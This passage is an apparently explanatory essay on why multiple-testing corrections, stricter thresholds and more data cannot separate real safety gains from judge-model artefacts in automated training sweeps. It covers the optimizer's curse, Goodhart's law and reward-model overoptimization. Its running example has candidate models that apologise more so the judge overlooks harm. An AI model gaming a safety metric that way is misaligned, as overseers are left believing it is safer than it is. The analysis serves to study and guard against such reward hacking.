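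Suppose the developer notices the apologies and deletes those 400 candidates from the finished list. The 12 that remain are all false about the metric, so a list with an FDR of 3% becomes entirely wrong. *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) points out that the usual guarantee covers only the complete set that the procedure returns. Even keeping only the smallest p-values can break the guarantee if the researcher decides how many to keep after seeing the results. The paper develops a method that identifies which smaller sets a researcher can report with the guarantee intact. A simpler remedy in this case is to run BH again on the 600 candidates without apologies, where it would select nothing in about 95% of sweeps.

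### What the result does and does not certify

If BH's assumptions hold, the list it produces supports the statements in the middle column of this table but does not settle those in the right column.

| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Over many sweeps, an average of at most *q* of the list is false about the metric | That a particular entry is correct, or that at most *q* of this list is false |
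| Effect | The metric effect is above zero, subject to that error rate | How large the metric effect is |
| Scope | The kind of prompts sampled, the models tested and the judge used | Other prompts, models or judges |
| Subject | The safety metric | The safety property |

Controlling the FDR at level α limits the average proportion of false discoveries over many uses of the procedure, including those in which it selects nothing. The proportion in a single list can differ greatly from that average. In a comment published with Benjamini's *Discovering the false discovery rate* (2010), the statistician Ernst Wit warns that controlling the FDR at level α and rejecting *r* hypotheses does not mean that α*r* of those rejections are wrong.

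*What FDR control doesn't do*, a blog post on gene-expression data, illustrates this with 1,000 tests of true null hypotheses that all have the same p-value. At a target of 10%, BH selects all 1,000 about 10% of the time and none otherwise. The lecture notes *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* use a similar example and show that it satisfies the positive-dependence condition. The FDR equals the target exactly, but every nonempty list contains only false discoveries. A sweep could come close to this if hundreds of nearly identical candidates answered the same prompts.

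Benjamini and Hochberg controlled the average share of false discoveries over all lists, including empty ones, which count as 0% false. They could not have promised a low share for non-empty lists alone, because if every null hypothesis is true, any list with entries is 100% false, whatever the procedure.

The average also does not apply equally to each entry. In the sweep of 1,000 candidates, the 400 apologetic ones have p-values near 10⁻¹⁶, while the ones listed by luck mostly have p-values above 0.001. An entry with a p-value of 0.01 is therefore almost certainly there by luck, even though only 3% of the entries on the list are.

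This matters when a developer wants to deploy a single candidate. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend controlling the family-wise error rate when researchers will choose one treatment from those that beat the standard, because a single error could then make the whole conclusion wrong. Following this advice in the example would guard against picking a candidate that scored well by chance, but the developer would still pick an apologetic one.

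Combining lists of discoveries can also raise the error rate. *What FDR control doesn't do* simulates two sets of 100 tests, each set with ten weak real effects and a target FDR of 10%. The combined list had an FDR of about 16%, because the longer of two lists is often longer due to extra false entries. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that control carries over to the combined results if each set of tests is large and contains some real effects. A developer with many small sweeps can do better by pooling the p-values and running BH once than by pooling the discoveries from each sweep.

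The size of an effect needs a separate calculation. Each of the 12 lucky candidates has a metric effect of zero but needed a measured gain of at least 0.75 points to get on the list. An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 0.72 points on either side of the measurement, so all 12 intervals wrongly exclude zero. Benjamini describes a correction, developed with Yekutieli, that raises the confidence level to 1 − *q* × (number selected)/*m*, which for 412 selections out of 1,000 is 97.9%. The wider intervals extend 0.85 points on either side, and about half of the 12 then include zero. For the apologetic candidates, the corrected intervals correctly cluster around a metric effect of 3 points, but they do not show how little of that effect is an improvement in safety.

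The result extends to new prompts of the same kind, but the sweep used only one judge, so its p-values don't reflect how verdicts would differ with another judge. One of the judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested called nearly every pair of answers a tie. With a judge like that, most or all of the 3-point gain would have disappeared, and BH would probably have returned an empty list.

Suppose the developer nevertheless announces: "Our agents found 412 validated safety improvements, and at least 95% of them are real." The figure of 95% turns an average over many sweeps into a fact about this list, and the word "safety" has replaced the judge's verdicts. A claim limited to what the sweep showed would be longer:

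> "Our agents proposed 1,000 training changes. We trained one model with each change and compared it with our current model on 5,000 fresh prompts, using a single judge model. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, with a target of 5%, selected 412 models for which the judge flagged fewer answers as harmful. If our p-values are valid and the tests are independent, then on average at most 5% of the models selected this way would show no reduction in flagged answers with unlimited prompts. We have not tested whether any of the 412 models causes less harm."

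## Why no correction of the p-values can remove the divergence

In the sweep of 1,000 candidates, every result that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) returned was false about safety. A derivation shows that if the developer knows nothing about the systematic divergence *B*, any procedure that uses only the metric must return almost nothing to limit the share of errors about safety, even when the improvements are real.

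### Two worlds with the same data

Most corrections take p-values as their only input. The lecture notes *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* describe this as an advantage, because the same procedure works with any kind of test and doesn't need the original data. It also means that a fact with no effect on the p-values cannot change which candidates the procedure selects. In a sweep, the p-values come from the judge model's verdicts.

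Imagine two worlds in which the judge flags 20% of the current model's answers as harmful and 17% of the answers from each of 400 candidates. Another 600 candidates have no effect on anything.

- In the **real-gains world**, the judge never errs. The 400 candidates give fewer harmful answers, so *T* is 3 points and *B* is zero.
- In the **artefact world**, every model gives harmful answers 20% of the time. The 400 candidates apologise more, and the judge overlooks some of the harm, so *T* is zero and *B* is 3 points.

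A developer who has only the verdicts gets data with exactly the same distribution in both worlds.

Suppose a procedure keeps the false discovery rate *about safety* at or below *q*, whatever *T* and *B* are. Let *R* be the number of candidates it selects.

1. In the artefact world no candidate is safer, so any list with entries is entirely false about safety. The false discovery rate about safety is therefore the probability that *R* ≥ 1.
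2. The guarantee requires this probability to be at most *q*.
3. The data have the same distribution in the real-gains world, so the probability that *R* ≥ 1 is at most *q* there too.

With *q* = 0.05, the procedure would return an empty list in at least 95% of sweeps in which 400 candidates really had made the model safer. Larger gains would not help, because even if the judge flagged only 5% of the candidates' answers, a *B* of 15 points could produce the same figure in the artefact world.

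The developer could meet the same guarantee by rolling a twenty-sided die and selecting all 1,000 candidates on a 20 and none otherwise. No procedure with the guarantee can select any candidates more often than the die does. Controlling a different error rate does not help, because when every selection is false, the family-wise error rate and the probability that more than, say, half the list is false also equal the probability that *R* ≥ 1.

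BH does not offer this guarantee, which is why it can find the 400 improvements in the real-gains world.

Statisticians call the underlying problem a lack of identification. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) defines a quantity as identified if any two possible worlds that produce the same distribution of observed data also have the same value of that quantity. The two worlds here produce the same verdicts but have different values of *T*, so the verdicts do not identify *T*. Identification concerns what a researcher could learn from unlimited data, so a larger sample would not fix the problem.

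Greenland (2010), in *Relaxation Penalties and Priors for Plausible Modeling of Nonidentified Bias Sources*, works through a simple case. A researcher wants to know what share of a population has had some exposure, but has only people's own reports. Write γ for the share who would report the exposure, and θ for the difference between that share and the true one. If *A* of *N* people report it, the likelihood (the probability of the data, viewed as a function of the unknowns) is proportional to

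γ^*A* (1 − γ)^(*N* − *A*).

Because the bias θ does not appear, the data do not constrain θ or the true share, γ − θ. In a sweep, the metric effect corresponds to γ, *B* to θ, and *T* to the true share. Greenland adds that researchers commonly proceed as if the reported and true shares were equal, an assumption "which no informed observer holds".

The derivation is also a special case of a known limit on hypothesis tests. Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, study problems in which a test's power, the probability that it rejects a false null hypothesis, cannot exceed its size, the highest probability that it rejects a true one. They trace the result to a 1956 paper by Bahadur and Savage on testing whether a population's mean is zero. If the population may have any distribution, a rare, enormous value can shift the mean but almost never appear in a sample,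 and no test can account for that possibility and still have power greater than its size.

Bertanha and Moreira use a theorem from Kraft to determine when a test's lowest power can exceed its size. Such a test exists if and only if the data distributions allowed by the null hypothesis, together with their mixtures, are a positive distance apart from those allowed by the alternative and their mixtures. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If *B* can take any value, the distance between the two collections in a sweep is zero, because every distribution of verdicts is compatible both with a safer model and with one that is no safer. *Testing the Solvability of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (2025) reports the same result in a different setting, where any test that controls its size does no better than rejecting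 at random without using the data.

Lazic gives nine reasons why corrections fail in practice, such as researchers' freedom to choose which tests to correct together. Fixing the analysis plan in advance would remove some of that freedom, but the two worlds would remain indistinguishable even if the developer followed every rule.

### A stricter threshold

The artefact world is an extreme case. A developer might reply that most candidates probably combine real improvement with divergence, and that a strict enough threshold would leave mainly the real improvements.

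To test this, let *T* and *B* vary independently across candidates, each following a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviations τ and β. This is a substantial assumption, and it already supplies information about *B* that the two-worlds argument withheld. Given a metric effect of *m*, the true improvement then has a mean of *m*τ²/(τ² + β²) and a standard deviation of τβ/√(τ² + β²). The probability that the candidate is false about safety is

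Φ(−*m*τ / (β√(τ² + β²))),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. With τ set to 1 point, this gives:

| Metric effect (points) | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36% | 44% | 48% |
| 1 | 4% | 24% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 8% | 33% |
| 3 | below 0.01% | 1.7% | 25% |

When the two spreads are equal, a candidate with a metric effect of 0.2 points is only slightly more likely than not to be safer, while one with an effect of 3 points almost certainly is. For *T* to be zero or negative when the effect is 3 points, *B* would have to be at least 3 points, and a value three standard deviations above the mean is rare. Requiring large effects therefore helps under these assumptions.

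But a strict *q* requires effects that are large compared with the sampling noise, and these are not always large effects. The Bonferroni threshold for 1,000 tests, a p-value of 0.00005, corresponds to a measured gain of 3.89 times *s*, and *s* shrinks as the developer adds prompts. The next table keeps τ = β = 1 and the noise of 26/√*n* points from the earlier example, and again ignores variation between training runs.

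| Prompts | Gain needed to pass (points) | Candidates selected out of 1,000 | Share of these false about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.5 | 7 | 4% |
| 5,000 | 1.4 | 164 | 9% |
| 50,000 | 0.45 | 375 | 19% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 500 | 25% |

The correction is equally strict in every row. With 500 prompts, it produces a fairly reliable list because the noise is so large that only big effects can pass. However, the list contains only 7 candidates, while about 500 of the 1,000 make the model safer. With more prompts, the correction finds many more of these, but small metric effects also start to pass, and in this model small metric effects are weak evidence about safety.

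A developer who wants large effects can test for them directly, using the null hypothesis that the metric effect is at most 2 points instead of at most zero. With τ = β = 1, only 3.9% of candidates with metric effects above 2 points fail to improve safety, and this figure does not rise as the sample grows.

Choosing the minimum effect requires some idea of β, though. If β is 2, a candidate with a metric effect of exactly 2 points has a 33% chance of being no safer. *Simultaneous Inference for False Discovery Proportions under Sensitivity Models for Observational Studies* (2025) warns that researchers cannot generally tell small treatment effects from small amounts of hidden bias. Large effects are more reliable evidence only if large biases are rare. Suppose real improvements are worth 1 point each and an apology artefact is worth 3. A 2-point minimum would then remove all the real improvements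 and keep all the artefacts.

### More data

The last row of the table describes what happens with unlimited data. Every candidate with a positive metric effect gets a p-value near 0, and every candidate with a negative one gets a p-value near 1. The threshold no longer matters, because a *q* of 0.05 and a *q* of 0.0001 both select every candidate that improves the metric. The error about the metric disappears, and the share of the list that is false about safety tends to

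arccos(τ/√(τ² + β²)) / π.

A drawing shows why. Plot each candidate as a point, with *T*/τ on the horizontal axis and *B*/β on the vertical. Because both follow the same bell curve and are independent, the cloud of points is round, and any wedge from the centre contains a share of the points proportional to its angle. The candidates that improve the metric fill half the circle, an angle of 180 degrees. Those that improve the metric without improving safety lie to the left of the vertical axis and fill a smaller wedge inside that half. When τ = β, the wedge is 45 degrees wide, so it holds 45/180, or 25%, of the selected candidates. The arccosine gives the angle of the wedge for other values:

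| β/τ | Share of the list false about safety, with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 35% |

The formula contains neither *q* nor the number of tests. It assumes that *B* averages zero across candidates. If τ = β = 1 and the judge's errors also add 1 point to every candidate's metric effect, the limit rises from 25% to about 38%.

Strict thresholds give way at sample sizes that developers can afford. Return to the 3-point artefact, which lowers the flagged share from 20% to 17%, and let each model answer its own set of *n* prompts. The standard deviation of the difference between the two shares is

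√((0.20 × 0.80 + 0.17 × 0.83)/*n*) = 0.549/√*n*.

The artefact reaches the Bonferroni threshold for 1,000 tests when 0.03 = 3.89 × 0.549/√*n*, so *n* is about 5,060 prompts per model. A candidate with this artefact passes about half the time at that size, and about 95% of the time with twice as many prompts. If both models answer the same prompts and their verdicts differ as in the earlier example, it takes fewer than 1,200 prompts to reach the threshold.

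Raising the number of tests from 1,000 to 1,000,000 makes the Bonferroni threshold a thousand times stricter, but the artefact still reaches it with only about 9,500 prompts per model. Smaller artefacts need more prompts, but any positive artefact reaches the threshold eventually. For example, one that lowers the flagged share from 20% to 19% reaches the threshold for 1,000 tests at about 47,500 prompts.

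The psychologist Paul Meehl described the same effect in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967). A theory in physics usually predicts a specific value, so more precise measurements are more likely to refute a wrong theory. A theory in psychology often predicts only that one group will score higher than another. Meehl argued that two groups almost never have exactly the same average, so a precise enough experiment will nearly always find a difference. Even if the theory is worthless, the difference will go in the predicted direction about half the time by chance, so the probability that an experiment supports the theory rises towards one half as precision improves.

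His evidence included a sample of more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors. Among 45 miscellaneous variables, such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, 91% of the pairs had a statistically significant relationship. Meehl (1990) later noted that more reliable measurements have the same effect as larger samples.

A sweep also tests weak predictions of this kind, because each candidate only has to improve the metric. If a candidate has no effect on safety and its *B* is drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, it passes the Bonferroni threshold for 1,000 tests about 0.2% of the time with 500 prompts, 9% with 5,000 and 33% with 50,000. The probability approaches 50% as the number of prompts grows.

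Meehl conceded that his argument is less convincing for true experiments, in which the researcher assigns the treatment, and a sweep is one. He still expected almost any noticeable treatment to have some effect. His example was a faint smell of peppermint, which can help people recall nonsense syllables they learned while smelling it. The same is plausible for language models, since retraining on different data usually changes at least some answers.

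A reader's comment on the blog post *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026) disputes part of the argument. When a theory predicts a positive difference and the true difference is negative, more data makes the failure easier to detect, so the test becomes more demanding. Likewise, in a sweep, more prompts remove the candidates that make the metric worse, but not those that improve the metric without improving safety.

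Meehl also observed that researchers who find a very small p-value tend to transfer some of their certainty about the result to their theory, even when they know that the two are different. The apologetic candidates' tiny p-values almost completely rule out luck as the explanation for the verdicts, but they would be the same if the candidates had really become safer.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that a larger sample can make us surer of a wrong estimate. His main example is polling before the 2016 US presidential election. Estimates from a large election survey suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With a correlation that small, reports from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are only as accurate as a simple random sample of about 400. If a pollster calculated the standard error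 as though the 2.3 million were a simple random sample, the estimate would be about 75 standard errors from the truth.

Meng points out that a small sample gives some protection because its wide confidence interval may still include the true value. The apologetic candidate's true improvement is zero, and an ordinary 95% interval includes zero about 79% of the time with 100 prompts, about 27% of the time with 500, and almost never with 5,000. According to an explanation quoted in the blog post *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), the problem is that the error bars cover only the sampling error when they should cover the total error.

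Meng's formula does not carry over directly to judge models, because it concerns which people end up in the data and assumes their answers are correct. He treats wrong answers as a harder problem. Bias from missing people also disappears once the data cover the whole population, whereas a judge that misreads apologies will still misread them even after grading every answer the model ever gives. Meng explains that a researcher cannot estimate the flaw from the sample itself, and could calculate it for the 2016 polls only because the election later supplied the true result. This limit also applies to judge models, and it is what matters for the two-worlds argument.

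### Whether the argument rules out all measurement

The two-worlds argument may seem to prove too much, since every instrument could have an unknown bias. If a thermometer reads 3 degrees lower today than yesterday, the room could be colder or the thermometer could be faulty, yet people sensibly trust thermometers.

They can do so because they know something about the thermometer's errors from other sources, for example from checking it in melting ice or comparing it with other thermometers. The argument applies only when *B* could be anything, and it leaves open how much a developer can learn once the possible values of *B* are limited. But it does show that the knowledge that limits them has to come from outside the metric.

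Bertanha and Moreira likewise do not claim that valid inference is never possible, and they advise researchers to restrict either the range of models they consider or the null hypothesis they test. *Robust Likelihood Ratio Tests for Incomplete Economic Models* (2019) shows that while the null and alternative hypotheses allow some of the same data distributions, no test can guarantee more power than its error rate. Once the two sets of distributions separate, the guaranteed power rises, and it approaches 100% as the sample grows.

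An upper limit on *B* has this effect in a sweep. Suppose the developer has good evidence that the judge's errors never add more than 2 points to a candidate's metric effect. That rules out the artefact world with its 3-point divergence, and the developer can test whether the metric effect exceeds 2 points. A candidate with an effect of 3 points now exceeds the null value by 1 point instead of 3, so it needs nine times as many prompts to reach the Bonferroni line, about 45,600 per model. But if it passes, the result concerns safety, and the ordinary corrections for multiple testing apply. *Multiple testing procedures under confounding* (2008) recommends the same order of steps for scientific studies in which a third variable may distort the results. One of its proposals first adjusts the results for an assumed amount of bias and then controls the FDR.

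Some methods appear to remove bias without outside information. *Confounder Adjustment in Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2015) deals with studies that run thousands of tests at once, such as those on gene activity. Hidden factors, such as differences between batches of samples, can distort many of the results together. The method estimates these factors from the data and adjusts each test for them. In simulations with reasonably large samples, BH controlled the FDR after this adjustment.

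Separating a hidden factor from a real effect still requires an assumption, for example that the treatment affects only a few genes. A developer could make a similar assumption and treat any gain that 400 candidates share as an artefact. This would remove the apologies in the artefact world but 400 real improvements in the real-gains world, and the developer could not tell from the verdicts which had happened.

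An imperfect metric can also be useful without any guarantee about individual candidates. In the model with independent bell curves, τ = β = 1 and unlimited data, candidates that improve the metric have an average true improvement of 0.56 points, compared with zero for the whole sweep and 0.80 for candidates that a perfect metric would select. With β = 2, the average for candidates that improve the metric is still 0.36 points, even though 35% of them are no safer. A developer who can tolerate some useless or harmful changes may reasonably use such a metric.

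These averages are positive because *T* and *B* are independent, so a higher metric effect tends to come with a higher true improvement. The relation can reverse if the candidates that exploit the judge most also do the most damage to safety. It reverses when the covariance of *T* and *B* falls below −τ², which for τ = 1 and β = 2 means a correlation below −0.5. The candidates that improve the metric would then make the model less safe on average.

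## How selection enlarges the divergence

A developer who has tested 1,000 candidates will often deploy only the one with the highest score. That candidate tends to have an unusually large systematic divergence between its score and its safety, and the divergence tends to grow with the number of candidates tested. Neither correcting for the number of tests nor retesting that candidate prevents this, because both address only sampling noise.

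### What the winner's score is made of

A candidate's measured improvement is *T* + *B* + *e*, so a candidate can rank first by making the model safer, by exploiting a weakness of the judge, or by luck. It would need an extreme value of one part to rank first through that part alone. Moderately high values of all three are much more common, so the winner is usually above average in each.

If the three parts are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, the average size of each part in the winner has a simple formula. The best prediction of *T* from *D* is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of *T* and *D* divided by the variance of *D*. Because *T* is unrelated to *B* and *e*, its covariance with *D* is just its own variance, τ². A candidate with a measured improvement of *D* therefore has an average true improvement of

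*D* × τ²/(τ² + β² + *s*²).

The numerator is β² for *B* and *s*² for *e*, so each part's share of the winner's score equals its share of the variance.

Suppose all three standard deviations are 1 point. The scores then have a standard deviation of √3, or 1.73 points. The highest of *N* draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Multiplying by 1.73 gives the winner's average score, and a third of it belongs to each part:

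| Candidates | Winner's score | *T* | *B* | *e* | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.67 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 2.58 |
| 100 | 4.34 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 3.29 |
| 1,000 | 5.61 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 3.89 |

The average winning score exceeds the Bonferroni threshold at every sweep size. The winner passes in about half of sweeps with 10 candidates, about 95% with 100, and almost all with 1,000. The threshold rises more slowly than the winning score because it is a multiple of the noise's standard deviation, which is 1 point, while the scores have a standard deviation of 1.73 points. The stricter correction in the larger sweep therefore does not stop the winner's divergence from doubling.

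If the developer retests the winner of 1,000 on fresh prompts with new training runs, the luck disappears and the expected score falls from 5.61 to 3.74. Half of the remaining score is divergence, but a developer who sees two-thirds of the gain replicate could easily take that as confirmation that the model is 3.74 points safer.

Retesting is still worth doing. In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) used 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando to look for quick metrics that could replace a slow one. He estimated how much the company would gain by basing its decisions on each quick metric. For one simple way of ranking the metrics, the estimated reward was 0.562 when he used the same customers' data to make the decisions and measure the payoff. It fell to 0.249 when he used different customers for each, so more than half of the apparent reward came from chance variation that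 affected both the decisions and the measured payoff.

Measuring every candidate more precisely from the start widens the gap between the metric and safety. With unlimited data, the winner of 1,000 has an average metric effect of 4.58 points, of which 2.29 are divergence, up from 1.87 in the noisy sweep. Divergence rises because luck no longer affects the ranking, which now depends only on true improvement and divergence. The true improvement also rises to 2.29 points, so the developer is still better off.

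### The optimizer's curse

Decision theorists call the winner's inflated score the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They showed that if a decision maker picks the option with the highest estimated value, its real value will on average be lower than the estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

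The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures after finding a mistake in their simulation. When the true values are spaced one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 first reported, even though the decision maker picks the right option 73% of the time.

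In a sweep, a retest reveals only the part of this disappointment that comes from noise, and a developer can discover the rest only by measuring safety itself.

The curse affects the forecast more than the choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that a decision maker can choose as well as possible and still be too optimistic about the result. In the table above, the top scorer is the best available choice because a higher score always means a higher expected *T*. The chance that the winner is no safer than the current model also falls, from about 16% with 10 candidates to about 1% with 1,000.

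The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average before using it. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) presents a version for companies that run many experiments. This version reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in real evaluations at Meta.

Shrinkage also works in a sweep, but it corrects only the estimate of the metric effect. Repeat runs give the developer the variance of the noise, here 1. Subtracting that from the variance of the scores, which is 3, leaves 2 for the metric effects. The shrinkage factor is therefore 2/3, which reduces the winning score from 5.61 to 3.74, the average score a retest would give. Predicting the true improvement would require a factor of 1/3, but the developer can't calculate that from the scores because they contain no information about how the remaining variance of 2 divides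 between τ² and β².

This affects which candidate the developer should choose when some kinds of candidate diverge more than others. Suppose τ and *s* are 1 point for every candidate, but β is 2 points for changes to the model's tone and 0.5 points for changes to its refusals. A tone change that scores 4 points has an expected true improvement of 4 × 1/(1 + 4 + 1), or 0.67 points. A refusal change that scores 2 points has an expected true improvement of 2 × 1/(1 + 0.25 + 1), or 0.89 points. The developer should prefer the refusal change, even though it ranks second on the metric.

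### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, makes the stronger claim that optimization "amplifies" slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want.

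Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that people often group under this name:

- **Regressional:** selecting for a high score also selects for the difference between the score and the goal. The winner's decomposition is an example.
- **Extremal:** the score and the goal are related differently at extreme values. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for.
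- **Causal:** someone changes the score without changing the goal, like a teacher who alters a student's grades.
- **Adversarial:** another party with different aims responds to the score. In a story about colonial India, officials paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Selecting from a fixed list of candidates is enough to produce the first two. The others require someone to act on the score, for example when an agent adds more apologies to its next data mix because the last mix scored well.

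Manheim and Garrabrant say that the regressional form cannot be avoided with an inexact metric, whereas *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest form to beat, by using Bayes' rule. Both are right. In the example, Bayes' rule gives the shrinkage factor of 1/3, which corrects the developer's expectations if τ, β and *s* are known, but it cannot remove the winner's 1.87 points of divergence.

Whether selection "amplifies" the divergence depends on how *T* and *B* are distributed and how they are related. If they are independent and normally distributed, the divergence in the winner grows from 0.89 to 1.87 points as the sweep grows from 10 to 1,000 candidates, and it would average about 2.8 points in a sweep of a million. The true improvement grows at the same rate, so searching harder still makes the model safer. The ratio of divergence to true improvement stays at β²/τ² however many candidates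 the agent tests, so selection increases the divergence without making it a larger part of the gain.

### Heavy-tailed divergence

The result changes if a few candidates have a divergence far larger than the rest. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, it is usually because one of them is enormous rather than both being fairly large.

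Suppose the divergence is heavy-tailed, the true improvement has a sufficiently lighter tail, and the two are independent. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, as the developer raises the minimum score, the average true improvement of the candidates that pass approaches the average for all candidates. Very strict selection is therefore almost no better on average than picking a candidate at random.

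A calculation shows how soon this can happen. If *T* follows a bell curve centred on zero and is independent of *B*, then with unlimited data the candidates whose metric effect is at least *x* have an average true improvement of

τ² × *f*(*x*)/*P*(*x*),

where *P*(*x*) is the share of candidates that pass and *f*(*x*) is the density of candidates exactly at *x*. If large metric effects become rare very quickly, most of the candidates that pass are only just above the line, and the ratio is high. If they become rare slowly, many of the candidates are far above the line, and the ratio falls.

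The table compares two sweeps with τ = β = 1 point. In one, *B* follows a normal distribution. In the other, it follows a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same standard deviation.

| Minimum metric effect (points) | Average *T* with bell-curve *B* | Average *T* with heavy-tailed *B* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 3.15 | 0.56 |
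| 10 | 5.10 | 0.31 |

At a minimum of 2 points, the two sweeps are almost the same. Beyond about 3 points, stricter selection reduces true improvement in the heavy-tailed sweep. About one candidate in 200 has a metric effect of at least 4 points, and about one in 900 reaches 6, so a sweep of 1,000 candidates will often have a winner in this range.

The average in the last column never goes below zero. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call this a weak Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing the metric is useless for the goal, as opposed to the strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between the metric and the goal determines which form occurs.

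Kwa and colleagues examined whether two reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, have heavy-tailed errors. In one test, the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked close to a bell curve. A targeted search for text with very high scores found only modest increases. However, the larger model's scores for random strings of text were harder to interpret, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible text. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tail of the whole score rather than of the error alone, although a light-tailed score usually implies a light-tailed error.

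A safety metric such as the share of flagged answers cannot be strictly heavy-tailed, because it is bounded. If the judge flags 20% of the current model's answers, no candidate can improve the metric by more than 20 points. But 20 points is still a lot when real improvements are worth about 1 point each. A single trick that avoids flags on most prompts, such as opening every answer with an apology, could put one candidate far above all the others.

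Light tails are not enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error has a light enough tail and is independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, stricter selection raises the average true value without bound. A footnote shows how this can fail without independence. In the terms of a sweep, let *T* have a standard deviation of 1 point, and let *B* have a standard deviation of 2 points for candidates with *T* between −1 and 1 and be zero for the rest. The error averages zero at every level of *T*, so the metric looks fair. But a middling candidate can reach a very high score through *B* much more easily than an excellent one can through *T*, so at strict thresholds nearly all the selected candidates are middling. (The footnote gives the limit of their average *T* as zero. It is in fact 1 point, because even among middling candidates the highest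 scores tend to go to those with the highest *T*.)

### Reward models under pressure

The best-known measurements of this kind are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly, and they had noticed that too much of this training made the answers worse. Collecting enough human judgements to measure the effect would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, which they called the gold standard, in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels and optimized answers against those.

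One of their methods was best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. This is the same operation as picking the winner of a sweep, applied to answers instead of training changes. As *n* increased, the gold score first rose and then fell, following the curve

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*).

Here α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to the significance threshold and the spread of divergence. The distance *d* is the square root of the KL distance, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. For best-of-*n*, the KL distance is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve with *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000.

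Their paper also derives the variance-share rule for bell curves. Under that rule, the gold score could never fall as the small model's score rose. It did fall, so the errors could not have been independent bell curves. Gao and colleagues mainly blamed the extremal mechanism, because heavy optimization produced answers unlike those the small reward models had learned from. For example, a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were better might keep rewarding length after it stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues, who found light tails in the reward models they tested, suspect that the errors were related to quality, so that the answers with the largest errors also tended to be bad.

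Larger reward models and more training data both gave better results. But Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data, and later work has filled that gap. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion in the original, and varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. In their simplified model of the problem, the gain in gold score cannot exceed

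σ√(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *K* is the KL distance, *M* is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of gold scores, and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. For best-of-*n*, *K* grows roughly as log *n*. Once *K* exceeds the other term, a wider search cannot raise the limit further, and only more information about what the gold standard prefers can. Such information has little effect per comparison. If the achievable gain is proportional to √(log *M*), 500 times as many comparisons raise it by only about 40%.

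The experiments fitted this pattern closely. For the smallest reward models, a curve in √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. A curve in log *M* explained 99.0%, so the test could not distinguish between the two, but it clearly ruled out growth in proportion to *M* or √*M*.

Both experiments are limited as evidence about safety metrics because their comparisons came from the gold standard itself, sometimes with random mistakes. More comparisons therefore brought the small models closer to that standard. If the labels had come from a judge that overrates apologies, more data would have taught the small models to overrate apologies more reliably. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the mismatch between the labels and what people want. Their result is a careful measurement on one family of models, with another model standing in for human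 judgement, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as proof of Goodhart's law.

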